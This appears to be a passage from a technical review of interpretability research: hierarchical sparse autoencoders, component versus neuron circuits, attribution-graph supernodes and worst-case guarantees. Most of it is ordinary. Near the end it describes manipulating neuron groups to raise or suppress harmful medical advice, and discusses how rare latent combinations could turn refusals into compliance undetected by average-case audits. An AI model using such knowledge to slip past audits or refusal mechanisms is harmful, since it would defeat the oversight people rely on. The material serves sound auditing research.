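The nested children were also very rare, at about one input in a thousand. The saving from absorption is proportional to how often parent and child occur together, which in the four-feature experiment was one input in twenty, about fifty times as often. So the missing merges are weak evidence against absorption, and they don't bear on the "short" latent in Gemma, which researchers observed directly. The missing recoveries matter more because, like the test with 3,200 known features that Korznikov and colleagues ran, they show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the features behind them. Two dictionaries of different sizes could therefore both have low error but fail to match because neither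 contains the network's features.

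## Does training a hierarchy into the features make it real?

The usual training objective discourages a dictionary from keeping both a general latent and a more specific one beneath it. Since 2025, several groups have changed the training so that dictionaries keep both, and their designs preserve general latents better. But a design that forces latents into levels will produce levels from almost any data, so it takes further evidence to show that the network has them too.

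### Small dictionaries inside large ones

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put a small dictionary inside a larger one, that one inside a larger one still, and so on, like Russian dolls. Let M be the list of sizes and x̂_m the reconstruction of an activation x from the first m latents alone. Apart from a term that revives latents which have stopped firing, training minimises

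Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over all m in M

Every level must therefore reconstruct the activations without help from later latents. Take the text with 300 fruit tokens again, 100 of them apples, and suppose that the fruit latent is in the first level and the apple latent only in the second. If the fruit latent fires on an apple, the first level misses only the apple direction, a squared error of 1. If it stays silent, the first level misses the fruit direction too, and the error is 2. With a sparsity penalty of weight λ at both levels, the part of the loss that depends on the degree of absorption δ is

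100δ² − 200λδ

which is lowest at δ = λ. For λ = 0.1, absorption stops at 0.1, whereas in an ordinary dictionary it would go all the way to 1.

Experiments on Gemma 2 2B are consistent with this. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents with five nested levels, the smallest of 2,048, and compared them with BatchTopK dictionaries, which fix the average number of active latents. With 40 active latents per token, the absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05 for the nested dictionary, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. The nested dictionary also needed only one latent per letter instead of three. However, its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72, and it took about 50 per cent longer to train.

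In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents had a latent for female words that did not fire on the name "Lily". A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents kept a complete latent for female words alongside more specific latents.

The levels in this design are nested subsets, since the small dictionary is the first part of the large one. The loss does not specify which specific latent belongs under which general one. Bussmann and colleagues drew the trees after training by matching latents according to how similarly they fire. Some latents matched several parents, but the diagrams show only the closest.

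### The cost of the small levels

Hedging occurs when there are too few latents, as in a small level. Chanin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka dictionaries reduce absorption but increase hedging.

The fruit example shows the trade. Suppose the fruit latent's output includes a share c of the apple direction. The first level alone does best with c = 1/3, and the second does best with c = 0, because there the apple latent can supply what is missing. If β is the weight on the first level's loss, the total error is

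β[200c² + 100(1 − c)²] + 200c²

which is lowest at c = β/(3β + 2). Giving the first level the weight β also changes the best degree of absorption, to λ(1 + β)/2β or 1, whichever is smaller. With λ = 0.1, and treating the two distortions separately, this gives:

| Weight β on the small level | Absorption δ | Share c of "apple" in "fruit" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary dictionary) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
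| 1 (standard Matryoshka) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| very large | 0.05 | 0.33 |

No weight removes both hedging and absorption, so Chanin and colleagues propose choosing one that makes the two roughly cancel. Hedging makes the general latent respond more strongly to the specific feature, and absorption makes it respond less. In artificial data with one parent feature and three child features, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect dictionary. On Gemma 2 2B, they used five levels and gave each level a fixed fraction of the next larger level's weight. A fraction of about 0.75 beat both the standard Matryoshka dictionary and the ordinary one on three measures, including splitting, and absorption stayed low. They expect both problems to persist, because one set of weights can't suit every family of features.

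Bussmann and colleagues had also tried weighting each level in proportion to the number of latents it adds. With their five levels, this gives each level roughly half the weight of the next finer one. The reconstruction harmed the model's predictions less, but absorption got worse. Results from both groups therefore point to a compromise that the researcher sets by picking a number, and what the "fruit" latent in the coarse level stands for depends partly on that number.

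### Giving each latent a parent

Three other designs record which latent belongs under which. The one by Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, builds on evidence that a language model represents "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a second direction that tells corgis from other dogs. A top-level dictionary finds the general concepts. Each of its latents owns a small autoencoder with, for example, 16 sublatents, which runs only when that latent is active:

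x̂ = Σ (z_j d_j + U_j SAE_j(V_j x)), summed over the active top-level latents j

Here z_j d_j is the general latent's contribution, V_j compresses the activation to a few numbers, and U_j expands the small autoencoder's output to full size. The design resembles "mixture of experts" models, which run only the parts selected for a given input. The loss adds a tenth of the reconstruction error from the top level alone to the total error, so that the general latents have to be useful by themselves.

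On Gemma 2 2B, these dictionaries reconstructed activations better than ordinary ones with the same number of top-level latents, which is unsurprising given the extra sublatents. They also had less absorption and less duplication across languages. To measure duplication, Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of a sentence with those on the last token of its translation, and counted the latents that appeared on only one list. The average for English and French was 8.4, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary dictionary.

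Each active parent keeps exactly one sublatent, even when none is relevant. When Muchane and colleagues ran the model on single words, the chosen sublatent was usually only weakly active. Some links also differ in kind from "a corgi is a dog". For example, the latent for the Bay Area has a sublatent for Stanford, which is a place within the region.

The feature forest of Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, keeps four complete dictionaries, of 2,048 to 16,384 latents, and trains them together. Its central idea is that a parent should equal the sum of its children. If f_p(x) is what latent p contributes to the reconstruction of x, the loss includes, with a weight of 0.01,

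‖f_p(x) − Σ f_c(x)‖², summed over p's children c inside the bars

Training also enforces this idea by replacing a parent's contribution with its children's in about 5 per cent of cases, chosen at random. The reconstruction still has to be accurate. Every 5,000 steps, training reassigns each latent to the latent one level up with the most similar encoder direction, except for the fifth of latents with the weakest matches, which get no parent.

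At 16,384 latents, the forest scored 0.922 for absorption, where 1 means no absorption, compared with 0.844 for a separately trained dictionary. The forest explained 71.0 per cent of the variance and the dictionary 71.2 per cent. At 2,048 latents, the separately trained dictionary already showed almost no absorption, and the forest scored slightly worse (0.983 against 0.988).

Luo and colleagues also predicted each parent's firings from its children's, on the rule that the parent fires whenever at least one child does. The mismatch was 21.3 on their scale, and 29.7 without the sum condition in the loss. This rule is close to the union condition for comparing dictionaries, but here the features are trained directly to satisfy it, so a good score partly shows that the optimiser worked. A parent with only one child can also match it perfectly if the child is a copy of the parent. Many parents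 must have one child or none, because each level has twice as many latents as the one above and a fifth of them have no parent, which gives an average of 1.6 children per parent.

### Parents that have nothing to do with their children

In Tree SAE, designed by Cao and colleagues, a child feature can fire only if its parent does, so every assigned pair has an activation coverage of 1. Like the Matryoshka loss, its loss requires the top level to reconstruct the activation alone, then the top two levels together, and so on. On GPT-2 small, absorption and splitting were about as low as in Matryoshka dictionaries, and reconstruction was better. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3 per cent of the time, so they covered different cases.

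Yet this design produced the latent that fires on a fifth of all tokens and the "time" latent with a political child. The way it assigns parents may have contributed. It periodically moves latents that have stopped firing to the parents with the most accumulated error per child, regardless of what the latents mean. A latent that fires constantly accumulates a lot of error, so it tends to receive many children.

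Cao and colleagues conclude that coverage is necessary for a parent–child relation but not sufficient. There is good evidence that it is not sufficient, including a similar pair they found in a Matryoshka dictionary, with unrelated meanings and a coverage of 0.98. But coverage is necessary only for concepts, not for trained latents, because absorption can push the coverage of a genuine pair far below 1, as the first-letter experiments showed.

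Their reconstruction condition can't replace coverage either. It requires the decoder directions of both parent and child to point towards the child's concept, which rules out irrelevant parents, but coverage is needed to rule out parents that are too narrow. For example, one latent fires on "Mon" and "Poly" as number prefixes. Its direction matched the concept of a "Monday" latent better than the direction of the "time" latent did, presumably because the prefix and "Monday" latents fire on similar tokens.

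The multi-level loss is supposed to produce pairs that meet the second condition. Let s_c be the cosine similarity between the parent's direction and the child's concept, and s_f the same for the child's own direction. Parent and child directions turn out to be nearly perpendicular, in which case the error that remains on the concept is about 1 − s_c² − s_f² for the ordinary loss and 2 − 2s_c² − s_f² for the loss with two levels:

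| | s_c | s_f | Ordinary loss | Two-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated parent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both contribute equally | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Parent takes over the concept | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss is the same in all three cases, while the two-level loss is highest when the parent is unrelated to the child. But the two-level loss is lowest when the parent represents the child's concept by itself and the child does nothing. A parent with several different children can't do that for all of them, so real dictionaries probably end up between these two cases. The derivation explains why related parents become more common but doesn't guarantee them. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs in their trees still violate the condition.

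### Less absorption without any levels

Lower absorption is the most consistent benefit of these designs, but a method without levels casts doubt on whether this shows that the imposed levels match the network's own. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces absorption to ordinary sparsity penalties, which treat each input separately and so allow a dictionary to represent "fruit" with one latent on bananas and another on apples.

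Their remedy looks at a whole batch of inputs. For each latent i, it finds the latent j with the most similar decoder direction and adds to the loss

ρ² (‖Z_i‖₂ + ‖Z_j‖₂)

where ρ is the cosine similarity between the two directions (or 0 if it is negative) and ‖Z_i‖₂ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations across the batch. For the 300 fruit tokens, this gives:

| | Ordinary penalty | Sum of the two norms | ρ² | New penalty |
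|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 300 + 100 = 400 | 17.3 + 10 = 27.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Full absorption | 200 + 141 = 341 | 14.1 + 14.1 = 28.3 | 0.5 | 14.1 |

Absorption lowers the ordinary penalty but raises the new one. Most of the effect in this example comes from ρ², which penalises similar directions. The sum of the norms alone would be lowest at partial absorption, with δ around 0.41. Jin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee therefore requires that the norms penalise the amount of absorption actually present. This condition held for 88 per cent of the absorption pairs they examined.

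They trained each type of dictionary five times on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and 100 active per token. The prediction score is 1 if replacing activations with their reconstructions leaves the model's predictions unchanged:

| | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.9597 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.9628 |

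Matryoshka dictionaries still have the least absorption, but Jin and colleagues get about four fifths of their reduction without parents, levels or any loss of accuracy. A low absorption rate therefore shows that a dictionary has kept its general latents intact, but it is little evidence of whether any tree built on them is correct. Their method also relies on the assumption that latents with similar directions are redundant, and they warn that it may suppress distinct features whose directions happen to be close.

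### A prediction about unseen word families

Another approach is to test whether feature dictionaries trained in the ordinary way already reflect a hierarchy taken from elsewhere. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) took its hierarchy from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, with "apple" under "fruit".

Their theory compares two ways of representing a family. Each member has the direction v + αr, where v is common to the family and r, which is perpendicular to v, is the member's own. Suppose that k members are active at once and every active latent costs λ. One latent per member reconstructs the sum perfectly at a cost of λk. A single latent for the family costs λ but leaves an error of α²k. The family latent is cheaper if

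λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α² = 0.25, this threshold is 0.5 for two active members and 0.31 for five. With only one active member, the family latent is never the better choice. The lower a family's threshold, the more its dictionary directions should align with the shared direction rather than the individual ones, so threshold and alignment should be negatively correlated.

The first test failed. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues had committed in advance to measuring how often members of a family share the same strongest latent, and to accepting a correlation of −0.6 or lower. In a public TopK dictionary for Pythia 160M, the correlation was +0.41. They attributed this to a flaw in the measure, which gives small families a higher score by chance. Using 50 families, they developed a new measure that compares decoder directions with the family's shared direction and with its members' directions. They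 then froze the measure and applied it to new families, where the correlation was −0.61 for 75 families at layer 6 and −0.91 for 41 families at layer 11. As a control, they replaced the members of each family with words from other families, and none of 500 draws gave a correlation as strong.

This is better evidence than a high score on a measure that training has optimised. The hierarchy came from outside, the dictionaries had no levels built in, and the test on new families could have failed, as the first test did. It still supports only a narrow claim. The new measure defines the shared direction differently at the two layers, and the layer-6 version didn't pass the control at layer 11. The theory concerns the number of members active at once, but the threshold for real families uses family size instead. The random families also didn't match the real ones in word frequency or spelling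 similarity.

An intervention was less informative about levels. Adding a family's shared direction to the activations at layer 6 raised the model's score for the correct category by 0.052, while adding a random direction had almost no effect. But adding a single member's direction also raised the score by 0.052. The model responds to the family as a whole, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the parent from the child.

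### Separating the network's structure from the tool's

Each of the four trained hierarchies meets, or aims at, one of the consistency checks because of how it works:

| Design | What training imposes | Check that this affects |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | the small dictionary is part of the large one | fine origins: always passed |
| Muchane and colleagues | a sublatent runs only when its parent is active | nested firings: always passed |
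| Feature forest | a parent should equal the sum of its children | union condition: a training target |
| Tree SAE | a child fires only if its parent does | nested firings: always passed |

A dictionary that passes the check in its own row therefore provides no evidence about the network. These dictionaries do show that nested latents can describe a network's activations almost as well as unrestricted ones. Imposing the hierarchy lowers explained variance by two percentage points in the Matryoshka dictionary and by 0.2 in the feature forest. These losses measure how much the hierarchy worsens the fit, much as the extra misfit does for a nested segmentation. A small loss could mean that the network is organised in that way, or that the restriction is so loose that almost any tree would fit.

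To test whether the tree reflects the model or the tool, a researcher could train a control with the same design but with parents assigned at random and fixed, keeping the number of children the same. If the random tree fits just as well and its parent-child pairs score as high for related meanings, the original tree reflects the tool. A network with random weights would serve as a second control, as it does for single dictionaries.

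Another test is whether different methods agree, similar to looking for the groups that all valid clustering methods share. Suppose a Matryoshka dictionary with matched parents, a feature forest and a Tree SAE are trained on the same activations from different random seeds. If all three put "corgi" under "dog", the link doesn't depend on one design's rule for assigning parents. Many latents don't reappear from run to run, so this test can't be applied to them.

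Only interventions on the network itself can show whether it uses the levels. Switching off a parent inside a Tree SAE silences its children because of the gating rule, regardless of what the network does. A more informative experiment is to remove directions from the model's activations. If the network uses the levels, it should still treat the animal as a dog when the "corgi" direction is removed, but lose what corgis have in common with other breeds when the "dog" direction is removed. In Pythia, parent and child directions had equal effects, which is expected if the family is real but the levels within it are not, or if the two directions overlap too much for the test to separate them. Making the directions perpendicular before the test, which Zhang, Yuan and colleagues name as the next step, would distinguish the two cases.

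## Do circuits of large parts and circuits of neurons tell the same story?

Researchers usually search for a circuit of components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) separately from a circuit of neurons. The two circuits can suggest opposite conclusions about the same behaviour, even though every MLP neuron belongs to exactly one MLP block.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits of components with circuits of MLP neurons in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They used six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, indirect object identification, finding an object's colour in a passage, and the easy and challenging parts of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The models have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

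Two attribution methods estimated the effect of patching each unit, because patching every unit separately would take too long. Both take the difference between a unit's activations on a clean and a corrupted prompt and multiply it by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's answer is to that unit's activation. EAP-IG averages the gradient over five points between the two prompts. RelP computes it once, using simplified rules for the nonlinear parts of the network.

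For each of 1,000 prompts i, the main analysis keeps the tenth of the units with the highest scores, which form the circuit C_i. The task's circuit S contains every unit that appears in at least half of these single-prompt circuits. Three measures describe it:

reuse = average of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i| over all prompts

necessity = (accuracy without a control set − accuracy without S) / normal accuracy

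specificity gap = (drop on the task without its own circuit) − (average drop on it without another task's circuit)

"Without" means that the units' activations are zero. The control set is a random set of units from outside S, of the same number and types. With all five models and six tasks taken together, the results were:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
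|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits thus stay much the same from prompt to prompt, but switching off a task's own circuit harms performance on that task hardly more than switching off another task's circuit. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but very little of each prompt's circuit reappears in the circuits for other prompts. Li and Subramani describe the neuron circuits as more necessary, but their averages support this only for RelP.

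The pattern was similar when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. They did not try values from individual corrupted prompts, which might change the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and this kind of resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

Some of the contrast is a matter of arithmetic. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so a tenth of its components is about 24, and EAP-IG filled nearly all of these places with MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22, however unrelated the tasks are. Reuse would be high even if the ranking of the blocks were random. In the Llama and Qwen models, heads fill at least half of the places, so the argument doesn't apply, yet the average specificity gap under EAP-IG was still between −0.6 and 2.7 points. The lack of specificity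 is therefore not just a side effect of having few blocks. (RelP's average of 5.4 comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, at about 13 points each.)

### Latents, sums and names

Features behaved much like neurons when Li and Subramani repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B, using the latents of published sparse autoencoders (about 16,000 per layer) as features. Mean reuse was 17.3 per cent for latents and 9.4 per cent for neurons, while reuse for components was at least 91 per cent on every task. The specificity gap, here given as a percentage of normal accuracy, was 28.3 for latents, 29.7 for neurons and −0.2 for components. The circuits needed only about a tenth as many latents as neurons (226 on average, compared with 2,242). On the three tasks with the highest reuse, dictionaries four times as large gave about the same reuse or slightly less.

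Addition was an exception at two levels. Its reuse was 41 per cent for latents but only 4 per cent for neurons, which accounts for most of the difference between the two averages. It was also the only task with clearly specific components. For each task, Li and Subramani identified the components that appeared for every prompt and excluded any shared with another task. When they switched off the remaining components for Addition, it lost 95 per cent of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost only 25 per cent. For every other task, switching off its remaining components reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

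Indirect object identification was an exception of another kind, because switching off its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Switching off the 256 latents that recurred in at least half of the prompts also left accuracy unchanged. But switching off each prompt's own strongest tenth of latents reduced the probability of the correct name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. This is plausible, but each prompt's own set is several times larger than 256, so some of the larger effect may be due to its size.

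### One block, two tasks

Both levels can be right, even though these results look contradictory. Suppose that tasks A and B rely on the same MLP block of 400 neurons. Each prompt uses 20 neurons, one that all of the task's prompts use and 19 that are each used by only a tenth of them. Task A then uses 1 + 10 · 19 = 191 neurons, and task B uses 191 others. Suppose also that each task fails completely without the one neuron that all its prompts use.

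| | Whole block | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit for A | the block | A's recurring neuron |
| Circuit for B | the block | B's recurring neuron |
| Reuse | 1/1 = 100% | 1/20 = 5% |
| Units that the two circuits share | all | none |
| Specificity gap (points) | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 − 0 = 100 |

The coarse account is evidence that both tasks need this block, and the fine account is evidence that they use different neurons inside it. An auditor could remove ability A by switching off the block, but this would also remove ability B. It would be a mistake to infer from the coarse circuit that the block exists for task A.

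In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) count two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or in where it runs. Explanations at different levels simplify the network differently, so they can't conflict by this definition. This is too lenient for an auditor, because accounts at different levels can make contradictory predictions about an intervention. If, according to the neuron account, the network needs certain neurons in a block for a task, but it can still do the task when someone switches off the whole block, at least one account is wrong. In the example above, the predictions agree.

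The example is consistent with what Li and Subramani found, but they didn't establish that real blocks work this way. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except those for the two sets of science questions. The shared blocks may contain separate neurons for each task, or they may do general work that every task needs, spread over so many neurons that few of them score highly. To tell these apart, a researcher could switch off task A's neurons in a shared block, then everything else in that block, and compare how much performance drops on task A and on another task, B.

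### From neurons back to blocks

Li and Subramani compared neuron circuits with component circuits only by how they were distributed over the depth of the model. They did not test whether the neuron circuits, grouped by block, reproduce the MLP part of the component circuits. Under EAP-IG, the neuron circuit lay earlier than the component circuit in only three of 30 combinations of model and task. Since component circuits also contain attention heads, this comparison doesn't show whether the two levels select the same MLP blocks.

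The test needs some care, because part of the agreement is guaranteed. A block's output is a weighted sum of its neurons, plus a constant. If Δ stands for the difference between the two prompts, z for the vector of neuron activations, y = W₂z + b₂ for the output and L for the score of the answer, then

Σ Δz_n · ∂L/∂z_n = Δy · ∂L/∂y, summed over all neurons n in the block

The neurons' attribution scores therefore add up to the block's score if the researcher measures the block at y, so the researcher would learn nothing about the network from a match.

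Selecting the highest scores can nevertheless produce circuits that don't match, even though each is correct by its own rule. A block of many weak neurons can enter the component circuit although none of its neurons enters the neuron circuit. The reverse can also happen. If a block has one neuron with a score of 0.4, another with −0.4 and the rest with 0, its total is 0, so the component circuit leaves it out, but a search for the strongest neurons still picks from it.

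A test that only checks whether each selected block contains a selected neuron is also too easy to pass. The average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B has 2,242 neurons, or about 86 per block, so even a random selection of that size would include neurons in every block. A more informative test would switch off only the selected neurons in each block, measure their share of the whole block's effect, and compare it with the share for the same number of random neurons from that block.

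*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* comes closest to linking the levels, but it imposes the link by disabling every neuron inside a disabled block after training. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, the method kept half of the MLP blocks and about 26 per cent of all inner neurons, or roughly 53 per cent of the neurons in the kept blocks. That figure was only about 18 per cent for a task that requires a year later than the one in the prompt. Accuracy was 96 per cent on the first task and 99 per cent on the second. So a nested pair of circuits can preserve a behaviour, and a block in a circuit can contain many neurons that the behaviour doesn't need. It is still unknown whether circuits from two independent searches would nest.

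### Disagreement within one level

A component circuit and a neuron circuit can differ for reasons unrelated to their levels. EAP-IG and RelP often find different circuits for the same task at the same level. The average overlap of their circuits (shared units divided by all units in either) was 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. If each circuit had 100 units, that would be about 37 shared components and 28 shared neurons. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, or about 72 shared components. The choice of method thus changed the component circuit more than the choice of task did. The contrast between reuse and specificity is more robust, since it appeared under both methods.

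A single method can also return different circuits for the same task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which a model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then other tokens, then A B C again, and must continue with D. They varied how common the tokens were in the training data and repeated each search three times, which gave 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections specific to one frequency range also helped with tokens from the other ranges, and a core of connections shared by most ranges kept at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model.

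As a control, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The procedure detected the difference in six models that relied on different components for the two rules, so it can find separate mechanisms. But they didn't look inside components, so models might still use different neurons or features for common and rare tokens.

Neuron reuse across prompts may be low because different prompts really use different neurons, or because the attribution method picks differently each time from a set of interchangeable ones. Testing one prompt's circuit on other prompts of the same task would help distinguish these explanations.

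Makou and colleagues also found that the way a circuit is tested can hide such differences. If a circuit includes only two of a component's 40 outgoing connections, many evaluations still keep all 40 because the component belongs to the circuit. Keeping every connection raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected ones. A component circuit has a similar advantage over a neuron circuit, because it includes all the neurons in each of its MLP blocks. Higher faithfulness at the coarse level may therefore only mean that the coarse circuit keeps more of the network.

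*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong non-uniqueness as the existence of two circuits that both nearly preserve a model's performance but share few connections. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* cites work that found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, including a very sparse one in which no single connection was essential.

In tiny networks, researchers can count the alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the function perfectly. Each circuit could be read as a series of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 readings. They also started from two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to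 look for each in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

The median number of circuit readings grew from 38 for networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 for those with five. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number. Language models learn many tasks, so these counts may not apply to them, but Makou and colleagues found that some non-uniqueness remains in models with over a billion parameters.

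One mismatched pair of circuits is weak evidence that the two levels disagree, because another fine-grained circuit might fit the coarse-grained one. A match is also weak evidence if a researcher tries many pairs and reports only the best. It would be better to fix the method in advance, repeat the search at each level, and compare the agreement between levels with the agreement among repeated searches at one level.

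### Groups of features as a coarse level

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, have features as nodes and show how strongly each feature contributes to others and to the answer. Such a graph is hard to read feature by feature, so the researchers manually grouped features that seemed to play similar roles into "supernodes". For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a graph of supernodes can show the model going from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin". This coarser graph can be inaccurate even if the feature graph is accurate.

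Grouping can even create a path that the network doesn't have. Suppose one input activates feature f, which promotes answer X, and another input activates feature g, which promotes answer Y. If someone merges f and g, the coarse graph shows a path from the first input to Y, but removing that input wouldn't change Y. The finer graph has no such path, so the coarse graph breaks the no-new-structure rule.

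Later methods automate the grouping. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, note that it was unclear what makes a good supernode, because earlier researchers had grouped features entirely by hand. They want the members of a group to have similar roles, the groups to have similar sizes, and no group to mix features with opposite effects on the output. Let u be the similarity between two neurons in which input tokens activate them, and v the similarity in which outputs they promote, with negative values set to 0. Their combined similarity on a prompt is

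2uv / (u + v)

Two neurons with the same inputs but unrelated outputs score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. The lower score discourages merges like that of f and g.

The resulting groups are not sharply separated, though. The silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1, compares how close each neuron is to its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group. It was 0.07 for 16 groups and 0.19 for 64, so many neurons would fit almost as well in another group. Arora and colleagues choose the number of groups by hand, and the method recomputes the groups for each number. The 64 groups therefore need not nest inside the 16, and none of the three criteria tests whether they do. The score for fixed boundaries would be easy to compute here.

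Other methods group features by their names. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) merges features that have the same role and the same name, usually the token on which the feature fires most strongly. The paper tests this by suppressing the features for one entity and amplifying those for another, then comparing the result with the same intervention on highly influential features chosen without regard to the groups. This control is useful because disturbing influential features will change the output however they are grouped.

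In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), the language model GPT-5 mini groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the others in batches, and then refines the groups. The first 50 features may largely determine which groups the rest can join, so repeating the procedure with a different starting set would be a simple test of whether the groups are stable.

Interventions can also expose a mismatch between a supernode and its label. On the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues switched off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" in Llama 3.1 8B, and the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent, as the label would suggest. They then studied a prompt that can trick the model into giving harmful medical advice. They divided the neurons into 20 groups and measured how often the advice was harmful when they switched off a group or doubled its activations. Without any intervention,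 the rate was 28 per cent:

| Label of the group | Neurons | Switched off | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first group behaves as its label suggests, and the second responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt, which makes harmful advice more likely. But switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it. Anyone who relied on these two labels would have predicted the opposite. Either label may be wrong, or its group may combine neurons with different functions. Splitting each group and switching off the parts separately would help show which.

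## Can the detail that a coarse explanation leaves out be ignored?

An engineer can design a safe bridge without considering quantum effects, to use an example from Lauren Greenspan's roadmap for research on this question. An auditor who reads a coarse account of a neural network can't assume that the missing detail is equally safe to ignore. Even if the groups nest and the levels have agreed in every test so far, a few neurons or latents that the account leaves out could still change the network's behaviour in a rare case.

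Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose borrowing renormalisation from physics, where physicists use it to identify which details of a system still matter in a coarser description. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

### How physicists drop detail

A renormalisation step first coarse-grains a description, merging or averaging away the finest details, and then rescales the units so that the new description can be compared with the old one. Repeating the step shows which properties grow and which fade.

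Sums of random numbers are a simple example. Take 1,024 independent numbers from the same distribution, add them in pairs, and divide each sum by √2, which keeps their spread the same. Ten such steps leave a single number:

| Property of the distribution | Change in one step | Change in ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | × 1.41 | × 32 |
| Variance | × 1 | × 1 |
| Skewness (lopsidedness) | × 0.71 | × 0.03 |

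Physicists call the mean a relevant direction because it grows, the skewness irrelevant because it shrinks, and the variance marginal because it stays the same. A prediction of the final number can usually ignore the skewness, but not a mean of 0.01, which grows to 0.32 over ten steps. Those ten steps give the same result as adding all 1,024 numbers at once and dividing by 32, which is an example of what scale-space theory calls the semigroup property. If the mean is zero, the distribution approaches a bell curve, which physicists call a fixed point because further steps leave it unchanged.

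### An average is not a ceiling

Greenspan and colleagues hope to show that some networks have separation of scales, which means that fine details can vary without much effect on the coarse behaviour. Let c be what the coarse account keeps, d what it discards, and X a measurable quantity that the auditor cares about. The guarantee they aim for is

|X(c, d′) − X(c, d)| ≤ ε for all permitted values d and d′

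The word "permitted" matters because a large enough disturbance to almost any part of a network would break it.

This is much stronger than a small average error. Suppose that X is the probability that a model carries out a harmful request, and that each discarded latent fires on a tenth of inputs, independently of the others. Two coarse accounts might discard the following:

| Discarded latents | Average change in X | Largest change in X |
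|---|---|---|
| Ten that each add 0.001 when they fire | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Three that add 1 if all of them fire, and otherwise nothing | 0.001 | 1 |

With ε = 0.01, both accounts satisfy an average-case bound, but only the first satisfies a worst-case bound. In the second, one input in a thousand turns a refusal into compliance. A thousand random tests would have a 37 per cent chance of missing this, and switching on the discarded latents one at a time would never reveal it. The average-case bound could also fail, because a new kind of prompt might make the three latents always fire together, which would raise the average change to 0.1.

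Despite their paper's title, Greenspan and colleagues consider a probabilistic bound more achievable than a strict one, which they describe as the ideal. A probabilistic bound might limit the change in X to 0.01 on 99.9 per cent of inputs. The second account satisfies this bound, so the bound would not protect against someone who searches for the remaining 0.1 per cent.

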